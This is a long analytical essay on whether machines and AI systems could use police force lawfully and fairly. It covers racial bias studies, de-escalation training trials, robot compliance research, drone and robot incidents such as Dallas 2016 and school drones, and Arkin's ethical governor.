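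Trained officers seem to do better than untrained people, though the results are mixed. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers were faster and more accurate than community members. Race affected how quickly the officers reacted, but only the community members set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 officers from Spokane, Washington, in a more realistic simulator and found that they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects and less likely to shoot unarmed ones. Officers who know that researchers are watching may behave more carefully than on the street.

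Studies of real encounters are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2019) found that Black and Hispanic Americans were more than 50 per cent more likely than white Americans to experience some force in encounters with police, but found no racial difference in shootings. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) objected that such comparisons include only people whom police have chosen to stop. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will on average be less threatening than the white people, so equal rates of force would conceal bias.

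The evidence on officers therefore weakens Human Rights Watch's comparison but does not show that machines would be fairer. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but the finding is a reason to check new ones, since a police machine that misheard a man's answer might treat him as uncooperative. Mustafa and Husain did not compare racial groups, because inferring race from footage raises its own problems, so their results can't rule out a disparity.

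Maryland's inspector general concluded that Omnilert had shown no bias against Allen, who is Black, because the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race. But a program that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for instance if few of them appeared in its training images. To find out whether Omnilert does, investigators would have to compare false alarms per pupil across racial groups. Allen's grandfather also suspected bias in the people who used the system, and asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white.

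## Can a machine de-escalate?

The chance that a man with a knife will lunge at someone depends partly on what the police do. It might be 30 per cent if two officers advance on him shouting, and 5 per cent if they step back and ask his name. De-escalation means using time, distance, cover and communication to reduce the need for force. A machine that only predicted what the man would do next could fail to account for how its own behaviour affects him.

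### Distance, time and talk

Distance matters because it gives an officer time. In 1983 Dennis Tueller, a police instructor in Salt Lake City, found that an attacker with a knife can cover 21 feet (6.4 metres) in about a second and a half, roughly as long as an officer needs to draw a pistol and fire. An officer standing closer than that to a man with a knife may feel she has to shoot as soon as he moves. If she backs away behind a parked car, she can see him start to move and still choose whether to shoot.

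Time makes other responses possible. Colleagues can fetch a shield, an interpreter can arrive, and a man who is drunk or furious may calm down on his own. Talking may then change what he intends. In the police rule set out earlier, distance and time add mild options to *O*, while talking can reduce the threat and therefore *K*, the most severe force the threat can justify.

Police have no agreed definition of de-escalation. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) compared twelve definitions and found that some describe a peaceful outcome while others describe a set of techniques. A machine could satisfy the second kind by working through every technique, even as the person it was dealing with grew angrier.

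For police, de-escalation is part of the legal duty of precaution. The law of war imposes no comparable duty towards a lawful target, except to accept surrender.

### A decision model for police

The College of Policing's *National decision model* turns this into a routine that British officers can use for any decision. Suppose they face the frightened man with the kitchen knife on the staircase.

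1. They gather information. They ask what is happening and also what they don't know. A neighbour might tell them that he has stopped taking his medication.
2. They assess the threat and form a working strategy. They ask how likely and how serious the harm is, what is causing the situation, and whether they are the right people to deal with it.
3. They consider which legal powers and policies apply.
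4. They identify options, looking for the one with the lowest risk of harm, and plan for what they will do if it fails.
5. They act, then check whether the result was what they wanted. If he is still holding the knife, they go through the model again.

The model is centred on a code of ethics, so at every step officers should also ask what the public would expect of them and whether they could explain their decision. The Police Executive Research Forum, a police research and policy organisation, teaches American officers a similar five-step routine called the Critical Decision-Making Model.

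A machine could repeat such a cycle many times a minute, and it might remember to check what it doesn't know more reliably than a tired officer would. It would have more trouble asking whether it is the right one to deal with the situation, because it would have to recognise when its own presence was upsetting the man. The College also accepts that officers may reasonably act outside policy if they have a good rationale. Few police chiefs would want to give a machine that permission, but without it the machine would have to follow a policy even in cases the policy's writers had not foreseen.

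### Does de-escalation work when people do it?

For years, police forces adopted de-escalation training without knowing whether it worked. In *Does de-escalation training work?*, Engel (2020) looked for evaluations of it in every profession. Engel and Cherkauskas recall that there were 64, mostly from nursing and psychiatry and none from policing. According to Police1, an American trade publication, Engel found slight to moderate effects but considered most of the research to be of questionable quality.

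The first strong evidence from policing came from Louisville, Kentucky, where the police tested a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT). The course teaches officers to deal with people in crisis who have no firearm, and covers the decision model, communication, and tactics such as pausing before acting and keeping enough distance to have time to respond (a "reactionary gap").

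CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a profile on a US Justice Department website, describes the trial. The police wanted all 1,049 officers to take the two-day course, so the researchers randomised the order of training instead of withholding it from anyone. They sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups, which started training in February, May and September 2019. In this stepped-wedge design, divisions still waiting for training served as the comparison for those already trained.

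In 2018, before the training, Louisville officers used force on 458 people, and the department recorded injuries to 124 members of the public and 80 officers. After training, the number of people officers used force on fell by 28 per cent compared with divisions not yet trained. Injuries fell by 26 per cent among the public and 36 per cent among officers. The records don't show how serious the injuries were.

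Engel, Corsaro and colleagues repeated the experiment in Indianapolis with 1,563 officers (*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, 2025). The department shortened the course to eight hours and left out the practical exercises. In the following year, the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6 per cent and the number injured by 25.2 per cent, but injuries to officers did not change significantly.

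Use of force in Indianapolis fell by 19.6 per cent, but arrests also fell, by 15.3 per cent, and fewer arrests mean fewer occasions for force. Force per arrest fell by only about 5 per cent, since (1 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.153) ≈ 0.95. Engel and colleagues treat 5 per cent as the lower limit of the training's effect and 19.6 per cent as the upper limit. The lower limit may be too low, because an officer who talks someone down may no longer need to arrest him.

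Engel and Cherkauskas found eight studies rigorous enough to show whether training changes what officers do on the street.

| Police | Course | People subjected to force | Public injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, shortened | −20% | −25% | no clear change |
| Camden County | ICAT | −40% (serious force) | not measured | not measured |
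| Chicago | Situational Decision-Making | −23% | not measured | −48% |
| Cincinnati | Own course based on ICAT | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Tempe | PATROL | no clear change | −58% | no clear change |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | no clear change | not measured | not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust | no clear change | not measured | not measured |

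In Camden, serious force fell compared with other large departments in New Jersey, but an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect of the training. Chicago measured officers' injuries by days off work, so its figure includes injuries that had nothing to do with force. Robin Engel led the trials in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati and also co-wrote the review, so independent replications would be valuable. Tactical Science, a newsletter about police research, describes one from an English police department, where twelve hours of training led to less use of force and fewer injuries to the public, with no increase in injuries to officers.

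The Virginia Beach trial matters most for machines that talk. McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026), in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, randomly assigned officers to training and examined their body-worn camera footage. The trained officers communicated better, but they used force as often as before. Nix, writing for the research team in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, suggests this is because force is rare and depends on many things besides communication, including the kind of call and how the other person behaves.

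The two courses that reduced force suggest that skills other than talking might matter. ICAT teaches officers where to stand and when to wait, while Chicago's course teaches them to consider other explanations for what they see before they react. This evidence is only suggestive, because Cincinnati's course drew on ICAT and had no measurable effect. But if better talking by human officers doesn't reliably reduce force, a police department shouldn't expect it to do so just because a machine is talking.

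### Would people obey a robot?

When an officer shouts "Drop it!" and a man holds on to his knife, the officer has evidence that the man may be dangerous. In *Hands Up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), a paper on automating police force, the philosopher Peter Asaro questioned whether a robot could infer as much. He argued that people may not understand a robot's command, trust it, or accept that it has any authority over them. Their apparent refusal would then be poor evidence that they are dangerous.

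Disobedience may be weaker evidence of danger when a robot gives the order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police give orders to 1,000 people, 100 of them dangerous. When an officer gives the order, 90 of the dangerous people disobey, and so do 90 of the 900 harmless ones, because they are confused or frightened. Half of those who disobey are dangerous. If a robot gives the same order, and 95 of the dangerous people and 450 of the harmless ones disobey, only 17 per cent of those who disobey are dangerous. A robot that treated disobedience as an officer does would usually be wrong.

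*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), a simulation experiment, reviews research on how people respond to robots in authority and finds mixed results. In one study, people were more likely to obey a robot security guard if it seemed human-like, but several others found that a robot's resemblance to a person made no difference. Another study found that people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot. Giving a robot more authority increased compliance in one experiment and reduced it in another.

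Cormier and colleagues had a human experimenter or a small robot tell volunteers to keep renaming computer files, a very dull task. With the human, 86 per cent of the volunteers carried on to the end, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. People can also obey robots too readily. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide 26 people. All of them followed it, although half had just seen it make mistakes while leading them to a room.

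These volunteers were not afraid of being shot or arrested, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the man on the staircase would do. The variation is more informative than any single figure. If compliance depends on how a robot looks and what it asks people to do, police would have to measure compliance for each machine before treating disobedience as a sign of danger. The problem might shrink as people got used to police robots. A robot could also repeat its order in several languages and display it in writing for a deaf man.

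### A drone in a garage

A suspect's silence can be misleading, whether a human or a machine gives the order. According to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house on 18 June 2026 where a man wanted for a parole violation was hiding. Someone had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and he was not answering negotiators. The deputies flew a drone inside and found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife. They thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait.

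The deputies taped a magnet for recovering vehicles to a drone instead of sending anyone in. The pilot flew it to within inches of the man's hand, and the magnet pulled the knife away. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that the deputies then established that he had an altered level of consciousness and was not planning an ambush. He had probably been unable to answer the negotiators.

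The remotely operated drone gave the deputies a milder option than a confrontation in a cramped garage, but they had to improvise it. A current AI model might well have suggested the magnet, but a machine limited to a fixed list of responses could not have used it.

The method has limits. A man who was fully awake could have moved the knife or struck the drone, and in another standoff in the same county a man shot down a police drone (CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*). The milder option also still required judgment. After taking the knife, the deputies sent in a police dog, which gave the man a minor bite. They may have been worried about the gun, but it is fair to ask whether they needed a dog to arrest a barely conscious man.

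### Machines that talk

Language models now talk fluently, and researchers have begun to use them to train police. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected real encounters between police and civilians for this purpose. They started with about 5,000 videos from social media, used a language model with human checks to select 1,500, and turned these into anonymous transcripts with 285,887 turns of speech. They set aside 150 encounters, averaging 18 minutes, for testing.

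The model plays the civilian and at each turn must give a believable reply to what the real officer said. Hasan and colleagues trained five small models that can run on portable equipment, such as a virtual-reality headset. Before this training, one model answered an order to get out of a car with "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." Afterwards it sounded much more like an angry driver.

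| Model | Realism score (out of 100) | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) before training | 35.4 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training | 62.1 | 0.38 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general model | 55.4 | 3.5 seconds |

Another AI model gave these scores, but two human specialists, one of them a police instructor, also preferred the trained Qwen model in a smaller blind test. Hasan and colleagues caution that the benchmark measures whether the replies are plausible, not whether practising with the model makes officers better, and that nobody should treat it as validated for field training.

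The study also provides little evidence about whether a machine could do the officer's job. In one part, a language model played the officer, but another model played the suspect. A simulated suspect may calm down because people in its training data often do, or because an agreeable model tends to give in eventually, while a real man on a staircase may stay agitated and refuse to cooperate.

Other research on language models leaves a similar gap. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents did better, as human negotiators might expect. But none of the agents negotiated with a person, and nobody could get hurt if the talks failed.

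*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) reports tests of how language models respond to people in distress. In one test, a user who had just lost his job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some systems listed bridges and missed the hint that he might be suicidal. Newer models would probably catch such an obvious clue, but a man shouting from behind a door may give subtler ones.

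He may also be hard to hear. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) found that software transcribed routine traffic stops well but made more mistakes when people were shouting. The software also separated civilians' speech less reliably than that of officers, who stand closer to the microphone. The study used small, older models, though. A newer one got fewer than 1 per cent of words wrong in the recordings that Hasan and colleagues checked, so mishearing may soon be a minor problem.

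A talking machine could speak to a person in crisis in their own language, answer insults without anger, and keep talking all night. Some people might respond to it, but researchers have not yet shown that it can calm an armed person whom it might also hurt.

### Promises, surrender and withdrawal

Persuading a man to put down a knife often involves a promise, such as "Put it down and nobody will hurt you." A machine can say this as convincingly as an officer can, but the marksman across the street and the arrest team on the landing also have to keep the promise, and they may not know the machine has made it. Human negotiators solve the same problem by checking with their commander. A machine would need a similar way to check, and the officers would have to treat its promises as binding. Otherwise it should promise only what it controls, for example that it will stay where it is.

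Even then, the man has to believe the machine. He can judge an officer by her face and by what he knows of people, but he can't inspect the machine's software. If a police force used a machine's promises to trick people, they would soon stop believing those promises.

Accepting a surrender also takes more than recognising raised hands. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was helping to direct a battleship's guns. The gesture worked because people were watching the video and could hold their fire, and other people later went to take the soldiers prisoner. A police machine would have to stop using force at once, make sure everyone else did too, and keep the man safe until someone could search him and treat his injuries. It would also have to recognise that he was surrendering if he dropped the knife but was too frightened to lie down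 as ordered.

Sometimes the best decision is to leave. If a man is alone in his flat, threatens nobody else and grows more agitated whenever he sees a uniform, the police may do better to withdraw and return with a nurse or a relative. They would first have to weigh the risk that he might hurt himself in the meantime. *The Implementation of LEDTA and the Value of a National Strategy* (Isaza and McManus, 2026) explains that the national training standards the US Justice Department published in August 2026 require courses to teach officers to reposition themselves, but only recommend teaching them to disengage.

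Engel and Cherkauskas describe a study of more than 1,300 reports on the use of force in Oklahoma City. Supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 per cent of the incidents, usually talking from a safe position or containing the person. Officers rarely disengaged, and the reports typically described doing so as inappropriate for the situation. Such reports leave out the encounters in which withdrawing worked, because officers file them only when force is used. A machine trained on them would have many examples of how to de-escalate while staying at the scene, but very few of when to leave.

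## Does a machine with no life to protect need less force?

An officer who stays near a man with a knife may have to shoot him to survive, but a machine in the same spot can let him stab it. The best case for police machines starts from this difference. Much police force is lawful only because someone is threatening an officer, so if the police keep their officers out of reach, they lose that reason for using force.

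### Nobody to defend

The officers who killed Philando Castile, Daniel Shaver and Ashtian Barnes all cited danger to themselves or their colleagues. If police had sent a machine to Castile's car window, it could have waited to see whether he was taking out a gun or a driving licence, because a shot at it would have damaged only equipment.

In the police rule set out earlier, replacing the officer with a machine means that the expected harm of an option, *H(o)*, no longer includes injuries to officers. The cap *K* also falls, because only danger to other people can justify severe force. Suppose a man with a knife in an empty car park charges at anyone who approaches. An officer might have no choice but to shoot. If a machine approached instead, shooting would not be justified, since he is endangering nobody else. The machine could retreat, keep him in view or let him break it.

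The UN's Basic Principles call for states to give officers shields, helmets and bulletproof vests "to decrease the need to use weapons of any kind". Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, cites Northern Ireland, where police used far less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. One example can't show how much of the drop came from the equipment, but it suggests that protecting officers can also make suspects safer. An officer who controls a drone from a distance is even better protected, and cannot fire out of fear for her own life.

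A machine's lack of a life to protect does not reduce the need for force when someone else is in danger. A woman crossing the street below a rifleman needs protection just as urgently if the police have sent a machine. An armed machine also has to guard its weapon, because a suspect who seized it might turn it on other people. Designers could make the weapon disable itself if seized, which would be better than letting the machine shoot to keep it.

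People might also wreck police machines more often if they learned that the machines never fight back. Police could arrest them for the damage later. But if an officer may not shoot a thief to protect property such as a handbag, a machine may not shoot a vandal to protect itself, since it is also property.

### Joh's question

In *Policing Police Robots*, the law professor Joh (2016) imagined a police robot detaining a man who then started shooting at it, and asked whether the robot could lawfully shoot back. American courts judge police force by whether it was reasonable, and Joh saw two reasons why that test would be hard to apply to robots.

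The *Graham* test allows for human weakness. Judges must remember that officers often have to decide in a split second and under stress, so an officer's mistake can still be reasonable. A robot feels no fear or anger. Joh asked whether the law should therefore let it use force in fewer circumstances than a human.

The legal test for police use of force also assumes an officer who might die. Courts have given considerable weight to officers' statements that they feared for their lives, even when the fear turned out to be mistaken. A robot has no life to fear for, and the law values life above property. Joh concluded that if robots are merely property, they should have no right to defend themselves against a human, even on police duty.

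Joh thought courts might not see robots that way. Some people want to punish cruelty to robots as the law punishes cruelty to animals, partly because violence against lifelike things may encourage violence against people. On that reasoning, a court might let a robot use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid destruction, perhaps only if a human authorised it. The comparison with animals may justify fining a man who smashes a robot, but it seems a poor reason to give him an electric shock to save one.

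Remotely operated machines raise a similar problem. The Supreme Court told judges to take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer "on the scene", and Enemark notes that, on a strict reading, nobody who uses force from a distance could rely on that standard. Courts would probably not read the phrase that strictly, since its purpose was to exclude hindsight. They would do better to ask whom the operator was protecting. *Garner* allows deadly force against someone who threatens the officer or others, and if the operator is in a van two streets away, usually only a threat to others could justify it.

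Danger to other people can still force a remote operator to hurry. If she is watching a man hold a knife to a child's throat, she may have no more time than an officer in the room, and would need the same allowance for mistakes.

### What distance costs

A remote officer gives up the mildest kinds of force. When police use force, they most often use their hands, for example to push someone back or hold an arm, and Enemark points out that a drone can't do this. It also can't handcuff anyone. Its mildest options are weapons that work at range, such as a Taser, rubber bullets or a chemical spray, even when a hand on the shoulder would have been enough. Sending only a drone therefore removes some of the least harmful options from *O* in the police rule.

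A ground robot could recover a few of them. Joh describes AnBot, a Chinese patrol robot that can grab people with a mechanical arm when its remote operator tells it to. It also carries an electric riot-control tool, which the operator might find easier to use.

Distance also affects what the officer knows. She has more time to check whether a man is holding a phone or a gun, but she sees him only through a camera and may misread his mood. Enemark therefore argues that an armed drone would probably satisfy necessity and proportionality against a lone sniper firing on a crowd from a tall building, because the threat is obvious. He considers a drone much less suitable against a hostage-taker surrounded by hostages, because an officer on the spot can negotiate with him and accept his surrender at once.

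Officers may also feel less responsible for people they never meet. *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that team members felt distant from the core police task of serving and protecting but remained strongly committed to it.

Crowds may react badly too. Enemark expected people to be angrier if they could not fight back against the machines attacking them. When he wrote, he knew of no police force that had used an armed drone violently. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

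### Cheaper force

Protecting officers also removes one of their reasons to avoid force. An officer who may get hurt wrestling a man to the ground has a reason of her own to keep talking, and she would lose that reason if she could spray him from a control room instead.

The term "less lethal" adds to the temptation. Heyns warned that officers might rely on the label and fail to ask whether they needed that much force, as Common Dreams (2015) reported. In the same year, according to Enemark, police in the Indian city of Lucknow reportedly bought five drones, and a senior officer suggested spraying pepper from them on an "unruly mob" if there was "any trouble", a much lower threshold than necessity. In North Dakota, a bill that initially banned all weapons on police drones was changed to allow less-lethal ones. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, blamed last-minute lobbying by the state's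 police association.

The spread of Tasers is probably the best available test of whether milder weapons reduce harm. If a new weapon halves the chance that a use of force injures someone, but police use force three times as often, they will injure 50 per cent more people.

Tasers seem to cause fewer injuries per use than fighting does. *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) examined more than 24,000 incidents from 12 American police agencies. Suspects were much less likely to be hurt when officers used a Taser or pepper spray than when they used physical force. In two departments with records from before and after they introduced Tasers, monthly injuries fell by 25 to 62 per cent.

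Chicago's experience was less encouraging. In 2010 the city gave Tasers to patrol officers, after previously keeping them mostly for supervisors. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, found that Taser use rose sharply while other kinds of force fell only a little. Fewer officers were injured, but injuries to civilians did not fall, and the study found no sign that police fired their guns less often.

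Carrying a Taser may provoke violence. In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019), Ariel and colleagues randomly assigned police shifts in the City of London to carry Tasers or not. Officers used force 48 per cent more often on the Taser shifts, although they hardly ever fired the devices. The researchers suggest that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. If so, a drone with a visible Taser might provoke violence that an unarmed one would not.

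Joh also cites a count of at least 48 people who died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, though the Taser did not necessarily cause every death.

These studies are better evidence about force that is easy to use than about officers who are out of danger. An officer with a Taser still stands in front of the suspect and may still be afraid, whereas an operator in another building need not be. Nobody has measured whether the loss of fear would outweigh the temptation to use force more often. To find out, a police department would have to count every use of force and every injury, because a fall in shootings could hide a large rise in the use of shocks and sprays.

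### Dallas, 2016

In July 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot to keep officers safe. Micah Johnson, an army veteran, had opened fire on officers at a protest march on the evening of 7 July, killing five and wounding several more. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him into the night. They then fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated the charge. David Brown, the police chief, said they "saw no other option but to use our bomb robot", because the alternatives would have exposed officers to grave danger.

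In January 2018 a grand jury declined to indict the officers, so they faced no criminal trial. The decision did not settle whether the killing met constitutional or UN standards, and it set no precedent for other police chiefs considering doing the same.

Lawyers disagreed about it from the start. Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, told *The Atlantic* that once lethal force is justified, the method hardly matters legally. Marjorie Cohn, another law professor, questioned whether lethal force was justified, because Johnson might no longer have been an imminent threat.

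There was evidence that he was. He was armed, had exchanged fire with officers during the standoff, and told negotiators he had planted bombs. But police had him cornered, and much of the danger Brown described would have arisen only if officers had rushed him. The robot gave them a reason not to rush him, but that alone did not justify killing him. If it could get close enough to blow him up, it could probably also have watched him or delivered tear gas while the officers stayed behind cover.

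The suspect's bomb threat is the best argument against waiting, since he might have been able to set something off. Police later found no bombs, but they couldn't have known at the time that there were none. Killing him may have met the "protect life" standard if they had good grounds to believe him, but it probably didn't if their main concern was the danger of an assault on his position.

### A robot in a virtual school

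A machine has no life of its own to defend, but sending one to a school shooting does not lower the limit on force, because police may already shoot the attacker to protect the children. The machine's advantage is that it can confront the gunman before any officer arrives and try something milder than a bullet.

McClurg and Alan Wagner, robotics researchers at Pennsylvania State University, tested this idea in virtual reality. They asked men, mostly students, to play a school shooter in a replica of Columbine High School, where two pupils murdered 13 people in 1999. Each man had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled pupils and teachers as possible. Two robots, one on each floor, predicted where he would go. An aggressive robot raced to that spot, while a passive one followed five metres behind him. Some robots had no special equipment, some used a siren and flashing lights, and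 others also released smoke.

| Robot | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, no equipment | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The most effective robot cut the number of victims by 46.6 per cent. That figure is imprecise because each group had only about 30 men. The published averages and spreads imply that the true reduction could plausibly be between about 9 and 24 victims per attack.

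The comparison group makes the finding less certain. McClurg and Wagner describe the men who faced no robot both as part of this study and as coming from an earlier one. If they came from the earlier study, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot, so differences in recruitment, pay or software could have affected the result.

The study was also exploratory. McClurg and Wagner had registered 45 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, about two would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each hypothesis. The result for the best robot remained significant after that correction, but the average effect of having any robot narrowly did not (*p* = 0.057).

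Most of the effect seems to have come from the smoke. Adding it to an aggressive robot with a siren and lights reduced the number of victims by more than a third, and this result also held after the correction. Adding the siren and lights made no clear difference, and neither did approaching aggressively instead of following.

Role-play has limits, since none of the men was angry, suicidal or afraid of the police, and none had planned the attack for months. McClurg and Wagner reply that earlier volunteers resembled real school shooters in how often and how accurately they fired and in how many people they hit. That is useful evidence about shooting, but it doesn't show how a real attacker would react to a robot, because none has faced one. He might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it.

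The simulation also gave the robots perfect information about the shooter's location and left no doubt about his identity. It did not measure whether smoke would slow pupils trying to escape.

### Drones in real schools

Companies have been trying to put Tasers on robots for almost twenty years. Taser International partnered with the robot maker iRobot in 2007, and in 2016, after the Dallas killing, its researchers discussed a Taser drone with potential customers at a police chiefs' conference. The company later renamed itself Axon. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for a remotely operated Taser drone to stop school shootings in June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

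Axon's ethics board had recently voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of such drones. Smith halted the project within days of the announcement, and nine board members resigned. They argued that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem and would distract from measures that might solve it.

Campus Guardian Angel, a company based in Austin, Texas, has since gone further and keeps small drones in armoured boxes inside schools. When a teacher presses an alert button, pilots in Austin take control and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The drones can distract him with noise, fire pepper balls or ram him. In a demonstration that appears in The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*, a drone knocked a punching dummy to the ground.

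Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, says the drones follow an "escalation of force process", according to Central Florida Public Media (2025). The US military used the same phrase for its checkpoint procedure in Iraq. Marston got the idea for the drones after seeing how well small drones worked against armed men in the war in Ukraine. Chengeta (2016) predicted in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules* that police would adopt weapons made for armed conflict because they are useful.

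Florida chose three high schools for the first trial. The company expected its drones to be ready there by the end of March 2026, but workers were still finishing the installation in August (WTXL, *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*). Deltona High School has 13 boxes of three drones, which cover places such as the cafeteria and the gym but not the whole building. By October its drones carried sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). Florida has also found money for three more districts.

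Georgia set aside $550,000 for five schools, to last until June 2027. Forsyth Central, one of the first five the state selected, declined to take part, according to The Current (2026), a local news outlet. When Blad reported on the trials in May 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach rests on unrealistic assumptions. Gunmen move quickly, and several teachers may press their buttons at once, so the pilots might not know where to go. The drones also can't get past a closed door unless someone opens it or they break a window. Marston compares the drones to fire sprinklers, which schools install in addition to holding fire drills.

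A drone pilot, unlike a sprinkler system, has to decide whom to target. Deltona has "guardians", school staff whom Florida law allows to carry guns, so an armed man in a corridor may be trying to protect the children, and ramming him could make the attack worse. The company says that its drones can confirm who the shooter is, but the pilot would have to do it within seconds, from more than a thousand miles away.

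The trials are unlikely to show whether the drones save lives. Blad counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States between January and late May 2026, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools. Even with 40 such shootings a year, the annual chance of one at any of eight average schools would be about 1 in 300. The trials could show much sooner how often someone presses a button by mistake, and what the pilots do when they find no gunman.

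## Can police standards be written into a machine?

The pilots in Austin can decide during an attack whether an armed man in a corridor is the killer or a guardian. If a machine had to decide without them, someone would first have to give it instructions, examples or the text of the law. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote such instructions for war, in a program they called an "ethical governor".

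### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a safe speed. The program sits between a robot's controls and its weapons, and checks every attack the robot is about to make. It first turns sensor data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a hospital". If these statements match a prohibition from the laws of war or the robot's orders, the program blocks the attack. It also blocks any attack that no order requires.

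If the attack passes both checks, the program searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It then uses a table to decide whether that damage is acceptable. The table ranks the importance of targets from 1 to 5. For example, a level 2 target justifies only low collateral damage, and only a level 5 target justifies high collateral damage.

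In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might still kill someone in the taxi.

Arkin and his colleagues answered the hardest questions before these simulations began. They gave the program the correct identity of each target and acknowledged that reliable identification was a major assumption. They also set the importance of the targets and filled in the table with invented values. The governor therefore applied a judgment about proportionality that people had already made.

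That can work in war when commanders are able to settle such questions before an attack. It works poorly in policing because the governor can only allow, adjust or block an attack, and never compares it with talking or waiting. Blocking an attack on enemy soldiers is normally lawful because the law does not require soldiers to attack, but police who hold back may let someone die whom they had a duty to protect. Arkin did not claim to have solved the police case. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) listed the possible use of military robots in policing among serious concerns that "remain unaddressed".

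### Rules and standards

A rule, such as "Do not attack near a cemetery", specifies in advance which facts settle the matter. A standard, such as "Use no more force than necessary", leaves more of the decision to whoever applies it. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives everyday examples of both. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, while a supermarket's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time is a standard, because the law does not set a fixed number of minutes.

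A programmer could try to replace a standard with rules, but any short rule gets some cases wrong. Suppose a police machine may never give an electric shock to anyone standing more than a metre above the ground. This rule would prevent some fatal falls, but it would also stop the machine from shocking a man who is stabbing someone on a stage. The programmer could add an exception for stabbings, and then an exception to that one for stabbings that a nearby officer could stop by hand. The exceptions would soon contain phrases such as "could stop" and "serious injury", which take as much judgment to apply as the original standard.

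The same fact can also count for an action in one case and against it in another. Stepping back from a man with a knife usually gives everyone more time, but in a flat it may leave a child alone with him. A programmer therefore cannot give each fact a fixed weight and add up the weights. People can also exploit a rule once they know it, for instance by climbing onto a wall slightly more than a metre high.

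### The police rule, clause by clause

Some parts of the police rule are much easier to write down than others.

| Clause | What the machine would need to know | What it would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which police powers apply here | Follow a fixed limit |
| Lawful aim | Why the police have come | Take the aim from a commander |
| Immediate threat | What he intends and how soon he could do it | Forecast, then apply a threshold |
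| Milder means first | Whether talking, waiting or leaving would work | Forecast, then apply a threshold |
| Least harm | What each option would do to this person | Forecast, then compare different injuries |
| Proportionality | What harm the force would prevent | Weigh one harm against another |
| Warning | Whether a warning would endanger anyone | Warn, unless it forecasts danger |
| Stopping in time | Whether he has given up or collapsed | Keep checking |
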